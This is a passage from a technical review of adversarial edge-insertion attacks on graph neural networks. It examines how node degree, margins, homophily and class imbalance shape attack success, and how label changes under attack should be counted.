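When Ngo and colleagues also used degree to select target nodes, attack success fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points (6.9 on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on Pubmed). For a GCN on Pubmed with a budget of one edge, the success rate of every attack except a near-random baseline fell by 21 to 24 points. Success fell even though the new selection adds the ten lowest-degree nodes as well as the ten highest, presumably because most randomly chosen targets already had few edges. By comparison, tuning the model instead of using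 fixed settings moved success rates up or down by about 5 points on average.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. Whether they do depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. One in five of the benchmark's targets is a hub, while ten nodes are only 0.4% of Cora. Random targets therefore give a better estimate of the share of Cora's papers an attacker could flip. The benchmark's mixture is more useful for comparing attacks across the whole range of degrees. It may also be more informative about networks whose typical node has many edges, the case that concerns Ngo and colleagues. Separate results for each degree, as in their table, serve both purposes because readers can weight the rows to match their own graph.

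### Fixed and scaled budgets

The first results broken down by degree, from the 2018 Nettack paper, look very different. Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of changes equal to the target's degree plus two, retrained the model after each attack and measured its accuracy on the targets.

| Degree | Accuracy on the clean graph | Accuracy after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
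| 6–10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11–20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21–100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

After the attack, the model misclassified almost every node, whatever its degree. Low-degree nodes had the lowest accuracy, but the widest difference between groups was under 5 percentage points, and low-degree nodes also had lower accuracy before the attack. Accuracy fell by about 87 points for nodes of degree 1 to 5 and 95 points for nodes with over 100 edges, so the attack added more error for high-degree nodes.

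These figures are compatible with the benchmark because the two studies gave hubs very different budgets. The number of false edges needed grows with degree, so five edges are rarely enough to flip a hub. Under the 2018 rule, a node with 100 edges gets 102 changes, three times as many as it takes to flip it in the earlier example with false neighbours that score −3. With a budget this large, nearly every node is flipped, so the results can't show which nodes needed more changes, only that a high degree doesn't protect a node against an attacker with enough edges.

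The tables also differ in the timing of the attacks, since the 2018 table covers poisoning and the benchmark's degree table covers evasion. This can't explain much of the gap, because Nettack's average success with one edge in the benchmark was 27.8% for evasion and 32.5% for poisoning.

A fixed budget suits an attacker who needs the same resources to add each edge. Someone who rents fake accounts and has to get each contact request accepted can add only a limited number of edges, whoever the target is. A platform that caps new connections per day imposes a similar limit. If this attacker can choose among many targets, low-degree nodes take the fewest edges to attack.

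A budget that grows with degree makes more sense for an attacker who is set on one particular node and will make as many changes as necessary. It could also represent an attacker who wants to avoid notice, since five new contacts in a day would stand out more on an account with two contacts than on a celebrity's. But a budget of degree plus two is a poor model of caution, because it lets the attacker triple the smaller account's contacts from two to six.

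A cautious attacker might instead add at most half as many edges as the target already has, rounded down. In the −3 example, this attacker fails at degrees 1, 2 and 5 and succeeds at degrees 20 and 100. The lowest-degree nodes can be the safest under a strictly proportional budget, because half of one edge rounds down to zero.

An attacker who wants to spoil as many predictions as possible can change only a limited number of edges across the whole graph. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked nodes one by one and found that most needed only a few false edges to flip. They also found that existing whole-graph attacks place many of their edges on nodes other than those that a single false neighbour would flip. Their own attack skips nodes with high degrees or wide margins and targets the rest. Such an attack is more likely to target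 low-degree nodes, which also take fewer false edges to flip.

### Nodes that one edge can flip

A low degree makes a node easier to attack, but attacks can also succeed on nodes with more edges. In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, adding one edge was enough to change the prediction for about 80% of the nodes in Cora. Only 36% of Cora's nodes have a degree of 2 or less, so at least 43% of all nodes had three or more edges and a prediction that one added edge could change.

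This rate is far higher than the 22% to 30% that Nettack reached with one edge in the benchmark. There are at least three reasons for this:

- Chen and colleagues tried every possible edge on the actual model, while the benchmark's attackers had to plan on a surrogate.
- They attacked every node in the graph, while a fifth of the benchmark's targets are hubs and another fifth have the widest margins.
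- They counted any change of predicted class, including changes at nodes that the model had already misclassified.

The exhaustive figure is therefore an upper limit on what one edge attached to the target can do to that particular GCN. The benchmark figures are closer to what an attacker without access to the model would achieve.

A low degree does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. In the benchmark, 12% of the attacks on degree-1 nodes in Cora and 16% of those in Citeseer failed, even though the attacker could probably change several edges.

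Attackers who add new nodes can design the false neighbour instead of searching the graph for one. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gave an attacker four fake nodes and one new edge per target. The attacker could see only the targets and their immediate neighbours. It could not see the model's weights, but it could submit a limited number of trial changes and observe the scores.

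The attack first calculates which fake features would do the most harm to each target. It then groups targets with similar weaknesses, links each group to one fake node and adjusts that node's features to suit the group. On Cora, the attack caused 99% of targets to be misclassified into a wrong class chosen in advance when there were three targets, and 72% when there were ten. With random features and links, the fake nodes' success rates were 7% and 5%.

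With three targets and four fake nodes, each target can have its own tailor-made fake neighbour. The targets were sampled at random over 100 rounds, so some must have had many edges, yet one fake neighbour was enough for the attack to succeed on nearly all of them. With ten targets, several have to share a fake node whose features are a compromise. Wang and colleagues compared degrees in this ten-target setting and found that targets with more edges were generally more robust. They suggest dilution as the reason. Their chart combines all degrees from 7 upwards because so few targets had that many edges.

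Together, the two settings suggest that the better the false neighbour fits the target, the less protection degree offers. The fake papers may be easy to spot, though, because the procedure keeps any change to their features that helps the attack, without requiring the resulting combination of words to look like a real paper.

### Separating degree from margin and homophily

A table of attack success by degree combines two effects. Each false edge carries more weight at a low-degree node, and low-degree nodes tend to start with smaller margins (distances to the decision boundary). Ngo and colleagues didn't equalise the margins of their targets.

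Zhu and colleagues tested how well five properties of a node predict whether an attack will flip its classification: degree, classification margin, clustering coefficient (how many of a node's neighbours are also linked to each other) and two measures of a node's importance in the network, PageRank and eigenvector centrality. They ran PGD, an attack on the whole graph, against a GCN and used these properties to predict which of the correctly classified nodes flipped. They ranked the properties with three statistical methods, and margin and degree ranked highest in most cases. When they trained a classifier on two properties at a time, degree and margin together usually predicted best.

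This suggests that degree carries some information that margin doesn't. The result is weaker evidence about how hard each node is to flip, because PGD shares one budget across the graph. A node may have kept its prediction only because the attack changed edges elsewhere, and if PGD tends to target low-degree nodes, degree will look more important than it is. The five properties also leave out homophily.

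Comparing nodes with equal margins wouldn't fully isolate the effect of degree either. Low degree partly causes thin margins, so matching on margin would remove part of the effect being measured. In a GCN, raw margins also grow with the square root of degree. A hub with the same raw margin as a node with two edges is therefore unusually close to the decision boundary for a hub, and the comparison would make hubs look easier to attack than they normally are.

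Homophily is a more serious confounder because it can vary independently of degree. If the well-connected nodes in a graph also have more uniform neighbourhoods, they will resist attack for both reasons. Chen and colleagues recorded degree alongside the share of nodes within two steps that belong to the target's class, so their data could partly separate the two effects. But they tested only one-edge attacks, which can't distinguish a node that needs two edges from one that needs 20.

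A better test would group nodes by the class mix of their neighbourhoods and then find the fewest edge changes that flip each node's predicted class. None of these studies did this. The averaging formula gives good reason to expect that degree would still matter, but it is unknown how much of the trend in the benchmark's table comes from degree alone.

### Larger and heterophilous graphs

Wang and colleagues also attacked two large networks, ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, again with one new edge per target. With 12 targets, they changed the predictions for 67% on ogbn-arxiv and 15% on Reddit. With 16, they changed 59% and 12%. The lower success on Reddit is consistent with dilution, since nodes there have about 100 edges on average, compared with about 14 in ogbn-arxiv. But degree may not be the cause, because the two graphs also have different kinds of features, and the attacker could query the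 model more than twice as often for each target on ogbn-arxiv.

In the benchmark, ogbn-arxiv was no safer than Cora, despite having more than three times as many edges per node. SGA, an attack that searches only a small region around the target, made a GCN misclassify 37% of the ogbn-arxiv targets by changing one edge and 59% by changing five, compared with 26% and 61% on Cora. These totals are weak evidence about the effect of degree, because the targets always include the graph's ten lowest-degree and ten highest-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues also used only one data split for ogbn-arxiv, and their table by degree covers only Cora and Citeseer.

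The results on heterophilous graphs are harder to reconcile with dilution. Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models, 34% of targets on Chameleon and Squirrel were misclassified after one change, compared with 28% on the three citation networks. After five changes, the rate was lower on Chameleon and Squirrel, at 47% compared with 52%. Squirrel is by far the densest of the benchmark's graphs, yet a GCN misclassified 70% of the targets there after a single change by PR-BCD.

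Thin margins may be the cause. Neighbours from many classes partly cancel each other out, which would leave even well-connected nodes near a decision boundary. The near-random baseline attack offers some support for this. It either links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or deletes one of the target's edges, and two of these changes caused 65% of targets to be misclassified on Squirrel but only 23% on Cora. The model may also have contributed, because the tuning options included a GCN that takes the maximum over neighbours instead of an average. A maximum can pass on one extreme value undiluted, however many neighbours there are.

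The choice of attack affected success even more than the choice of graph. On Squirrel, PR-BCD easily fooled the GCN, but Nettack caused the same model to misclassify only 1.9% of targets with one change and 2.1% with five. Testing with Nettack alone, the strongest attack on the citation networks, would have made this GCN seem almost impossible to fool.

Ngo and colleagues do not break down their results by degree for either heterophilous graph. The proofs by Zhu, Jin and colleagues predict that the most harmful kind of neighbour can change with degree on such graphs. Counting the edges an attacker needs at each degree could test this, and would also show whether low-degree nodes are still the easiest targets when hubs also have small margins.

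## When a new edge changes the correct label

The attack rates so far count a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the node's original label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, object that the original label may no longer be correct. Anyone can confirm that an altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, but graphs are much harder to inspect. Because most nodes have few edges, an attacker with even a small budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. If neighbours are evidence of a node's class and most of that evidence changes, a model may be right to change its prediction.

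### Edges as evidence of class

To test this objection, Gosch and colleagues needed graphs in which they could calculate the right answer. They used the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a recipe for artificial graphs. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, describe it as a widely used test for GNNs. With two classes, A and B, the recipe has three steps:

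1. A fair coin decides each node's class.
2. The node's features come from a bell curve centred on the average for its class.
3. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

Gosch and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes with $p$ = 0.63% and $q$ = 0.15%, so a typical node has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora.

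Suppose that the classes are equally large, the features are uninformative, and the class of every other node is known. If a node has $a$ neighbours in class A and $b$ in class B, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (a-b)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

The last logarithm is 1.44, so each A neighbour multiplies the odds of class A by about 4.2, and each B neighbour divides them by the same factor. The neighbours' combined effect on the odds therefore depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

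If a node's only neighbour is in class A, the odds are 4.2 to 1 that the node is also in A. Adding one edge to a node in class B makes the odds even, and adding a second makes them 4.2 to 1 in favour of B. If a node has 20 neighbours in class A, it takes 20 added edges to class B to make the odds even, and 21 to tip them in favour of B.

In the earlier averaging example, eight false edges were enough to flip the model's prediction for a node of degree 20. The evidence for that node still favours the original class after 19 false edges, so an attacker can add anywhere from 8 to 19 and fool the model without changing the best answer. At degree 1, one false edge flipped the prediction and two are enough to make the evidence favour a different class, which leaves almost no such range.

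Removing an edge can also change the correct label. Gosch and colleagues prove that removing a same-class edge shifts the odds between two classes exactly as far as adding a different-class edge. Swapping a node's only class-A neighbour for a class-B neighbour therefore reverses the odds.

Informative features add a fixed amount of evidence, whatever the node's degree. Let $K$ be the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations of the bell curve. For a class-A node with typical features, the features add $K^2/2$ to the log odds. If all $d$ of its neighbours are also in class A, the evidence favours B only after more than

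$$d + \frac{K^2}{2 \times 1.44}$$

added edges to class B.

| $K$ | Best accuracy from features alone | Edges needed at degree 1 | Edges needed at degree 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | 68% | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 83% | 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 93% | 5 | 24 |
| 5 | 99% | 10 | 29 |

Good features therefore protect low-degree nodes far more than high-degree nodes, relative to their degree. At $K$ = 3, they more than double the number of edges needed at degree 1 but add only three to the 21 needed at degree 20. Even at $K$ = 1, where they don't change these counts, they break the tie that one false edge would otherwise create at degree 1.

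### How often a small budget changes the best answer

Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each value of $K$ and added 1,000 new nodes to each graph, one at a time. They then connected each new node to nodes of the other class. They counted the correct label as changed if these edges changed the answer of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more likely class given the recipe for generating the graphs and every other node's label. No classifier can be more accurate on average. The table gives the percentage of new nodes whose correct label changed.

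| Added edges | $K$ = 0.1 | $K$ = 1 | $K$ = 2 | $K$ = 3 | $K$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Node's degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

Changing one edge seldom changes a node's correct label, but changing two more edges than the node's degree nearly always does, unless the features are informative. The two extra edges matter so much because, when all the original neighbours share the node's class, changing only as many edges as the degree can produce at most a tie between that class and another. Nettack was allowed the two extra changes when it defeated the model at every degree.

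The number of changes that the reference classifier withstands grows linearly with the node's degree. For $K$ up to 3, this number rarely exceeds the degree on average.

Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution doesn't prevent the correct label from changing either. An attacker can take an edge between two class A nodes and an edge between two class B nodes and swap one endpoint of each, so that both edges join an A node to a B node. Every node keeps its degree, and enough swaps turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

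### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a changed graph adversarial only if the model was correct before the change, the reference classifier's prediction stays the same, and the model's prediction changes. They also define the opposite failure, over-robustness, in which the reference classifier's prediction changes but the model's does not.

Over-robustness is the share of a model's apparent resistance to attack that comes after the correct label has changed. In the test, the attack had a budget equal to the target's degree and added false neighbours from the other class whose features resembled the target's. At $K$ = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's resistance and 35.6% of the resistance of a model that ignores edges. By the usual measure, the second model would be perfectly robust, because changing edges never changes its answer.

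The figures depend heavily on the attack. Against Nettack, the GCN's over-robustness at $K$ = 0.5 fell to 11.4%, and against a gradient attack on the actual model it fell to 7.6%. The same GCN can be too sensitive to some false neighbours and not sensitive enough to others because it uses neighbours' features but not their known labels. A neighbour with extreme features can flip the GCN's prediction too early, while one that resembles the target may have little effect, even if its label is known to be different.

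Some of this insensitivity is ordinary error, since a model that makes poor use of genuine edges will probably also miss the evidence in added ones. On clean graphs at $K$ = 0.5, the GCN was 71.5% accurate and the reference classifier was 90.3% accurate. Duranthon and Zdeborová also found that GNNs can fall well short of the best achievable accuracy on CSBM graphs.

Gosch and colleagues recommend combining GNNs with label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along edges. At $K$ = 0.5, the combination raised the GCN's clean accuracy to 86.1% and lowered its over-robustness against lookalike neighbours from 30.3% to 20.9%. They also recommend testing with strong attacks, preferably adaptive ones, because weak attacks can give misleading rankings. Under one attack that adds random different-class edges, label propagation on its own looked like the least robust method, but after Gosch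 and colleagues corrected for changed labels, it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5.

On real graphs, the correct label after an edge is added can't be calculated, because the process that generated the graph is unknown. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, Gosch and colleagues connected each target to papers that resembled it but belonged to a single wrong class. The prediction for the median degree-1 node stayed the same through more than ten added edges. They suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they couldn't test this directly. By contrast, the strong attacks in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues flipped 88% of degree-1 targets on Cora, which shows how much attack success at low degree depends on the choice of false neighbour.

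### Labels that a new edge cannot change

A paper about neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds a citation to it, and an honest customer is still honest after a fraudster sends them money. Even in the CSBM, a coin flip determines each node's class before any edges exist. An attack changes only which class best fits the altered graph if we assume all its edges are genuine.

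Research on finding communities in tampered graphs treats the original labels as correct. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a block model without features. The labels are set first, then an adversary adds or removes a small fraction of the edges, and the algorithm has to recover the original labels. *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection* (2022) uses the same standard even when the adversary can rewrite all the edges of some nodes.

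If the label is fixed in this way, a successful attack causes an error, but the error may be unavoidable. Suppose a class-A node has uninformative features and one A neighbour, and an attacker adds edges from it to two B nodes. A genuine class-B node can have the same neighbourhood. A classifier that is given only the altered graph has to assign both nodes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Nodes with no edges pose a similar problem even without an attack because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, the graph's structure gives no useful information about their labels.

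A classifier designed to account for tampering should give suspect edges less weight. Suppose attackers add edges from B nodes to nodes of both classes, as often as genuine same-class edges occur. A B node is then only about 1.6 times as likely as an A node to have an edge to a given B node, instead of 4.2 times. About three such edges would be needed to offset one trustworthy A neighbour. The reference classifier of Gosch and colleagues doesn't account for tampering, so some of the behaviour that they call over-robustness could be a reasonable response to it.

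The objection does hold for some labels. If the task is to identify a person's circle of friends, new friendships can change the correct answer. It may also matter who created the edge. A paper's authors choose its references, which give some evidence of its topic, but they can't control which papers cite it. The usual versions of the citation datasets don't record which paper cited the other.

### How later studies handle the problem

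Some later studies limit how much of a node's neighbourhood an attacker can change. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue that making more edge changes at a node than its degree usually changes its correct label. On most of their datasets, they cap the changes at half the node's degree, rounded down. With a budget of 25% of the edges, their attack on Cora-ML cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.5% to 48.5% with the cap, and to 38.0% without it. The capped attack thus caused about three quarters of the accuracy loss of the uncapped one.

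Like the proportional budget described earlier, the cap prevents an attacker from using degree-1 nodes as targets or false neighbours. This excludes single-edge attacks on these nodes, even though such attacks often leave the correct label unchanged. It also excludes many of the low-degree false neighbours that other attacks tend to use.

Dropping the cap creates a different problem when engineers train a model on attacked graphs to make it more robust. In a demonstration on a small social network, a model trained against uncapped attacks learned to ignore the graph almost entirely, while one trained against capped attacks still used the graph.

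In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeat the objection about low-degree nodes and try to design an attack that preserves the label. They look for graph changes that keep each node's internal representation close to a mixture of representations from its own class. Because these representations come from a trained GNN, the test of whether a node has kept its meaning relies partly on the kind of model under attack. The paper also uses CSBMs as a separate check.

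Other recent work keeps the older standard. *Blackknife* (2026) treats the original label as correct and pairs every added edge with a deletion, so the target's degree stays the same. In the two-class example, one such swap would reverse the odds for a node with a single neighbour. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) counts any changed prediction as a valid attack because attackers don't know the true labels.

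### Reading attack rates on low-degree nodes

A paper's topic doesn't change when an attacker adds citations, so the misclassification rates on Cora and Citeseer measure real errors. They don't show how many of those errors a better model could have avoided, and that share probably varies with the node's degree.

Suppose an attacker connects a node to five class B nodes in the two-class example. If the node began with one A neighbour, it now has four more neighbours in B than in A, giving odds of over 300 to 1 for the wrong class. Typical features outweigh this only if $K$ is above about 3.4, where features alone would classify about 95% of nodes correctly. If the node began with ten A neighbours, it still has five more in A than in B, and the odds remain over 1,000 to 1 for the right class. A model that misclassifies the node in the second case has used the evidence incorrectly, but in the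 first case there may be too little evidence left to classify it correctly.

The steep fall in attack success with degree may therefore partly reflect how much genuine evidence survives, as well as how strongly the GNN reacts to each false edge. But not every success at low degree should be discounted, because Cora has seven classes, and five false neighbours from five different classes don't make any one of those classes more likely than the original. The benchmark doesn't report how the false neighbours were distributed across classes, so the share of unavoidable errors is unknown.

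Attacks with a single edge are easier to interpret. In the CSBM at $K$ = 1, one edge changed the best answer for only 9.1% of nodes, while Nettack with one edge fooled models on 22% to 30% of the Cora targets. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many of the models' errors were avoidable. Results broken down by degree and number of false edges would show where false neighbours begin to outnumber genuine ones.

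Beyond that point, a classifier needs information that the attacker can't supply by adding edges, such as reliable features or a human check. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) studies human checks through an algorithm that chooses which nodes' true labels to request after an adversary has altered the graph.

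## Why rare classes have weak decision boundaries

A node in a rare class can be easy to flip to another class even if it has many edges. A model learns its decision boundary, the line that separates the classes, from labelled nodes. For a rare class, this line is often badly placed or too close to the class's own nodes. The class may have few labels, it competes with more frequent classes, and its nodes tend to have many neighbours from other classes. These problems often occur together, but each can weaken the boundary on its own.

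### Few labels

Consider a simple classifier that averages the scores of each class's labelled nodes and assigns every other node to the class with the nearer average. If a class has $n$ labelled nodes, and a mislabelled node with score $x'$ takes the place of a correct example with score $x$, the class average moves by

$$\frac{x' - x}{n}$$

In a class with five labels, one wrong label is a fifth of the total, so it moves the class average ten times as far as it would in a class with 50.

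Suppose the rare class's labelled nodes score +1 and the large class's score −1, so the boundary is at zero. An attacker then gives the rare-class label to a node from a third class that scores +6. If the rare class has five labels, including the false one, its average rises to 2 and the boundary moves to 0.5. If it has 50, the boundary moves only to 0.05. Now suppose a rare-class node and its 20 neighbours all score +1, and each false neighbour the attacker adds scores −3. Before the label attack, the attacker needs eight false edges to flip this node. Afterwards, the attacker needs seven if the class has 50 labels, but only four if it has five.

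If the attacker instead gives the rare-class label to an ordinary large-class node, the rare class's average falls to 0.6 and the boundary moves to −0.2. This makes rare-class nodes harder to flip and large-class nodes easier.

Having few labels is a problem even without an attacker, because the average of five random examples is about three times as noisy as the average of 50. Yun and colleagues use class averages to decide which of two specialised models should classify a node. They point out that when a class has one labelled node, its average depends on that node alone. Their averages worked better when they added neighbours and similar nodes that probably belonged to the same class. In their tests on Cora with five rare classes out of seven, an ordinary GCN was 64.9% accurate when each rare class had two labels and 55.1% when each had one.

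Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Node Selection for Imbalanced Graph Node Classification*, found a similar sensitivity to individual examples. They studied a method that enlarges rare classes by mixing existing nodes into artificial ones. Its accuracy on an imbalanced version of Cora depended heavily on the random seed, which they traced to nodes with unusually few neighbours of their own class. When they built the artificial nodes only from such nodes, accuracy fell sharply with all three types of GNN they tried, but it stayed high when they used only nodes with typical neighbourhoods. The bad examples were selected by chance here, but an attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt could presumably do at least as much damage.

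A GCN learns weights instead of storing class averages, so the edge counts above are only a guide. None of these experiments corrupted labels on purpose.

### Class frequency

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated classifier learns from data with ten large-class nodes for every rare-class node, it adds this ratio to whatever it infers from a node's features and neighbours:

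$$\log\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid x)}{P(\text{large}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid\text{rare})}{P(x\mid\text{large})} + \log\frac{n_{\text{rare}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

Here $x$ is everything the classifier knows about the node, and $n$ is the number of nodes in each class. With a 10 to 1 imbalance, the last term is −2.3, so $x$ must be ten times as likely under the rare class as under the large one to make the odds even.

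In the earlier two-class graphs, each neighbour shifted the log odds by 1.44, so a handicap of 2.3 is worth about 1.6 neighbours. Suppose a node has three neighbours of its own class and uninformative features, and the number of edges gives no clue to its class. If the classes are equally large, an attacker needs four false edges to make the other class more likely. With a 10 to 1 imbalance, the attacker needs two if the node belongs to the rarer class and five if it belongs to the larger one. A rare-class node with two neighbours of its own class and one from the large class has log odds of −0.9 for its own class, so the classifier gets it wrong even without an attack.

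This handicap doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the effect of having few labels. It is the same when the rare and common classes have 5 and 50 labels as when they have 500 and 5,000.

In a GNN, the bias comes from training. *Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs* (Wang and Hou, 2021) explains that the training loss is a sum over labelled nodes, most of which belong to large classes. Those classes therefore determine most of each weight update, both in the layers that build a node's representation and in the layer that picks its class. *GraphSB* (Zhu, Rui and Wang, 2025) derives that if influence along a path doesn't depend on the degrees of its nodes, the rare class's training signal relative to the large class's is inversely proportional to the imbalance ratio.

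A bias towards the larger class is sometimes justified. If real accounts outnumber bots ten to one, a classifier that takes this into account makes fewer errors overall, although it misses more bots. The bias is harmful when the training labels exaggerate the imbalance. Yun and colleagues gave small classes far fewer labels but tested on equal numbers from every class, so any preference for the large classes was unjustified on the test set.

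The figure of 2.3 is a reference point rather than a measurement. GCNs tend to be overconfident, as Li and colleagues noted in their work on popular false neighbours, and an overconfident model isn't calibrated.

### Mixed neighbourhoods

Even in a homophilous graph, a rare-class node may have many neighbours from other classes, simply because there are so many more nodes in those classes to connect to. Suppose an edge is nine times as likely between two given nodes of the same class as between two of different classes. For a class that makes up a fraction $f$ of the graph, the expected share of same-class neighbours is about

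$$\frac{9f}{9f + (1-f)}$$

In a class with half the nodes, 90% of a node's neighbours belong to the same class. That share falls to 50% for a class with a tenth of the nodes and 8% for a class with a hundredth, even though nodes in all three have an equally strong tendency to link within their class.

To see how this affects an attack, suppose same-class neighbours score +1, genuine neighbours from the other class score −1, and the attacker's nodes score −3. The target's own features score +1 and the boundary is at zero. The table shows how many false edges are needed to change the target's predicted class under plain averaging.

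| Degree | 90% same-class neighbours | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 28 | 14 | 1 |

When half of a node's neighbours belong to the other class, the two halves cancel out, leaving only the node's own features to classify it. One false edge is then enough to cause a misclassification, whatever the node's degree. A large neighbourhood protects a node only if most of the neighbours belong to the node's own class.

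A well-trained model can recover some of this protection. Large-class nodes in this example average close to −1, while the mixed rare-class nodes average about zero, so the best boundary lies near −0.5. An attacker then needs five false edges to flip a rare-class node of degree 20, almost as many as the six needed for a node with 90% same-class neighbours. But the model has to learn this boundary from the rare class's few labels, and the class-frequency bias pushes the boundary back towards the rare class.

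Deeper models mix the classes further. Zhu, Rui and Wang show that the distance between the average rare-class node and the average large-class node shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, unless the learned weights compensate. Under plain averaging, the factor is the sum of the two classes' shares of same-class neighbours, minus one. It is 0.80 for two equal classes in the nine-to-one example, and 0.49 when one class holds a tenth of the nodes. After two layers, 64% of the distance remains in the first case and 24% in the second. Averaging also reduces random noise, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean more errors on clean data. But an attacker who can find a neighbour with extreme features has less distance to cover.

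### Ambivalent and distant message passing

*Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) names two ways in which a rare-class node's surroundings can mislead a GNN. One is ambivalent message passing, in which the node receives much of its information from other classes. The measure is the number of other-class nodes in its neighbourhood divided by the number of same-class nodes, so a node with three neighbours from other classes and one from its own has a value of 3.

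A node suffers from distant message passing if its neighbourhood contains labelled nodes but none from its own class. Liu and colleagues count nodes more than one step away only if they can be reached along a path that stays within a single class after leaving the starting node.

The paper proves that the rare class in a two-class random graph is worse off on both measures. For direct neighbours, the ambivalence of the rare class is $\rho^2$ times that of the large class, where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio. In the nine-to-one example, with classes of 10% and 90%, the ratio of other-class to same-class neighbours is 1 for the rare class and 1/81 for the large one, which matches the predicted factor of $9^2 = 81$. The difference grows over wider neighbourhoods.

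For distant message passing, the proof gives

$$\frac{\delta_{\text{rare}}}{\delta_{\text{large}}} \approx \frac{1-r_{\text{rare}}}{1-r_{\text{large}}}\; e^{(\rho-1)\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of a class's nodes that are affected, $r$ is the share of the class that has labels, and $\beta$ is the average number of same-class neighbours of a rare-class node. Labelling more rare-class nodes reduces the first factor but not the exponential one. Liu and colleagues calculate that closing the gap on Cora would mean labelling practically every paper in the smallest class.

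That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. The proof uses the chance that a node has no *labelled* neighbour of its own class in place of the chance that it has no neighbour of its own class at all. The two are close only if most nodes have labels or the model uses information from nodes many steps away. If a node has two direct neighbours of its own class on average and 5% of nodes have labels, the first chance is 90% and the second is 14%. Without this approximation, the rare class is still worse off, but by much less.

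On PubMed, a real graph, Liu and colleagues measured an average ambivalence of 1.357 for the smaller class and 0.179 for the larger one, equivalent to about 58% and 15% of neighbours coming from other classes. Distant message passing affected 4.0% of the smaller class and 0.4% of the larger. Class size explains only part of the gap in ambivalence. If the figures are for direct neighbours, PubMed's class sizes account for a difference of at most about 2.5 times, but the measured difference is 7.6 times, so the smaller class must also have a larger share of its links to other classes than its size requires.

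Both problems lowered a GCN's accuracy, especially for the smaller class. Much of the drop came from a small group of rare-class nodes that had at least as many neighbours from other classes as from their own, or no labelled node of their own class nearby. These nodes probably have thin margins, for the reasons Subramonian and colleagues give, so they are likely to be easy to attack too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* treats the position of labelled nodes as a separate form of imbalance, because two classes with the same number of labels can have them in very different parts of the graph.

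Wang and Hou provide evidence from more graphs, using a label difference index that is 0 for a node whose neighbours all share its class and 1 for a node whose neighbours all belong to one other class. The index is lower if the neighbours are spread across several other classes. Across five datasets, smaller classes generally had a higher average index, and accuracy fell as the index rose. This also happened within large classes, so having neighbours from other classes makes a node harder to classify whatever the size of its own class. When Wang and Hou added layers to their models, the newly misclassified nodes nearly always had a higher average index than the nodes the shallower model had classified correctly.

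One small class in Flickr, an image-sharing network, was an exception to this pattern because its accuracy was low even though its neighbourhoods were fairly uniform. Wang and Hou attribute this mainly to the large classes' influence on the training loss, which would make it a case of class-frequency bias without mixed neighbourhoods. Conversely, *Distance-wise Prototypical Graph Neural Network in Node Imbalance Classification* (2021) found that rare classes with the same imbalance ratio could have quite different scores. It suggests, but does not test, that the classes' different positions in the graph are the reason.

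### Recall on clean data

In their benchmark *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much recall rare classes lose before any attack. Recall is the share of a class's test nodes that the model classifies correctly. They sorted each dataset's classes by number of training labels and cut each class in the smaller half to a tenth as many labels as the largest class. They left the graph and test set unchanged and did not compensate for the imbalance. The table gives a GCN's average recall over five runs on seven of the datasets.

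| Dataset | Recall on large classes (%) | Recall on small classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.9 | 41.3 |
| Citeseer | 75.4 | 28.3 |
| Pubmed | 96.8 | 32.1 |
| DBLP | 85.5 | 8.3 |
| Elec-Computers | 78.0 | 51.1 |
| Elec-Photo | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| SportsFit | 89.6 | 73.3 |

On DBLP, a citation network, the GCN missed more than nine in ten small-class papers. The best of the 12 methods tested found 30.4% of them, but its recall on the large classes was only 71.3%. These figures are for clean data, so they measure ordinary error and not the effect of an attack.

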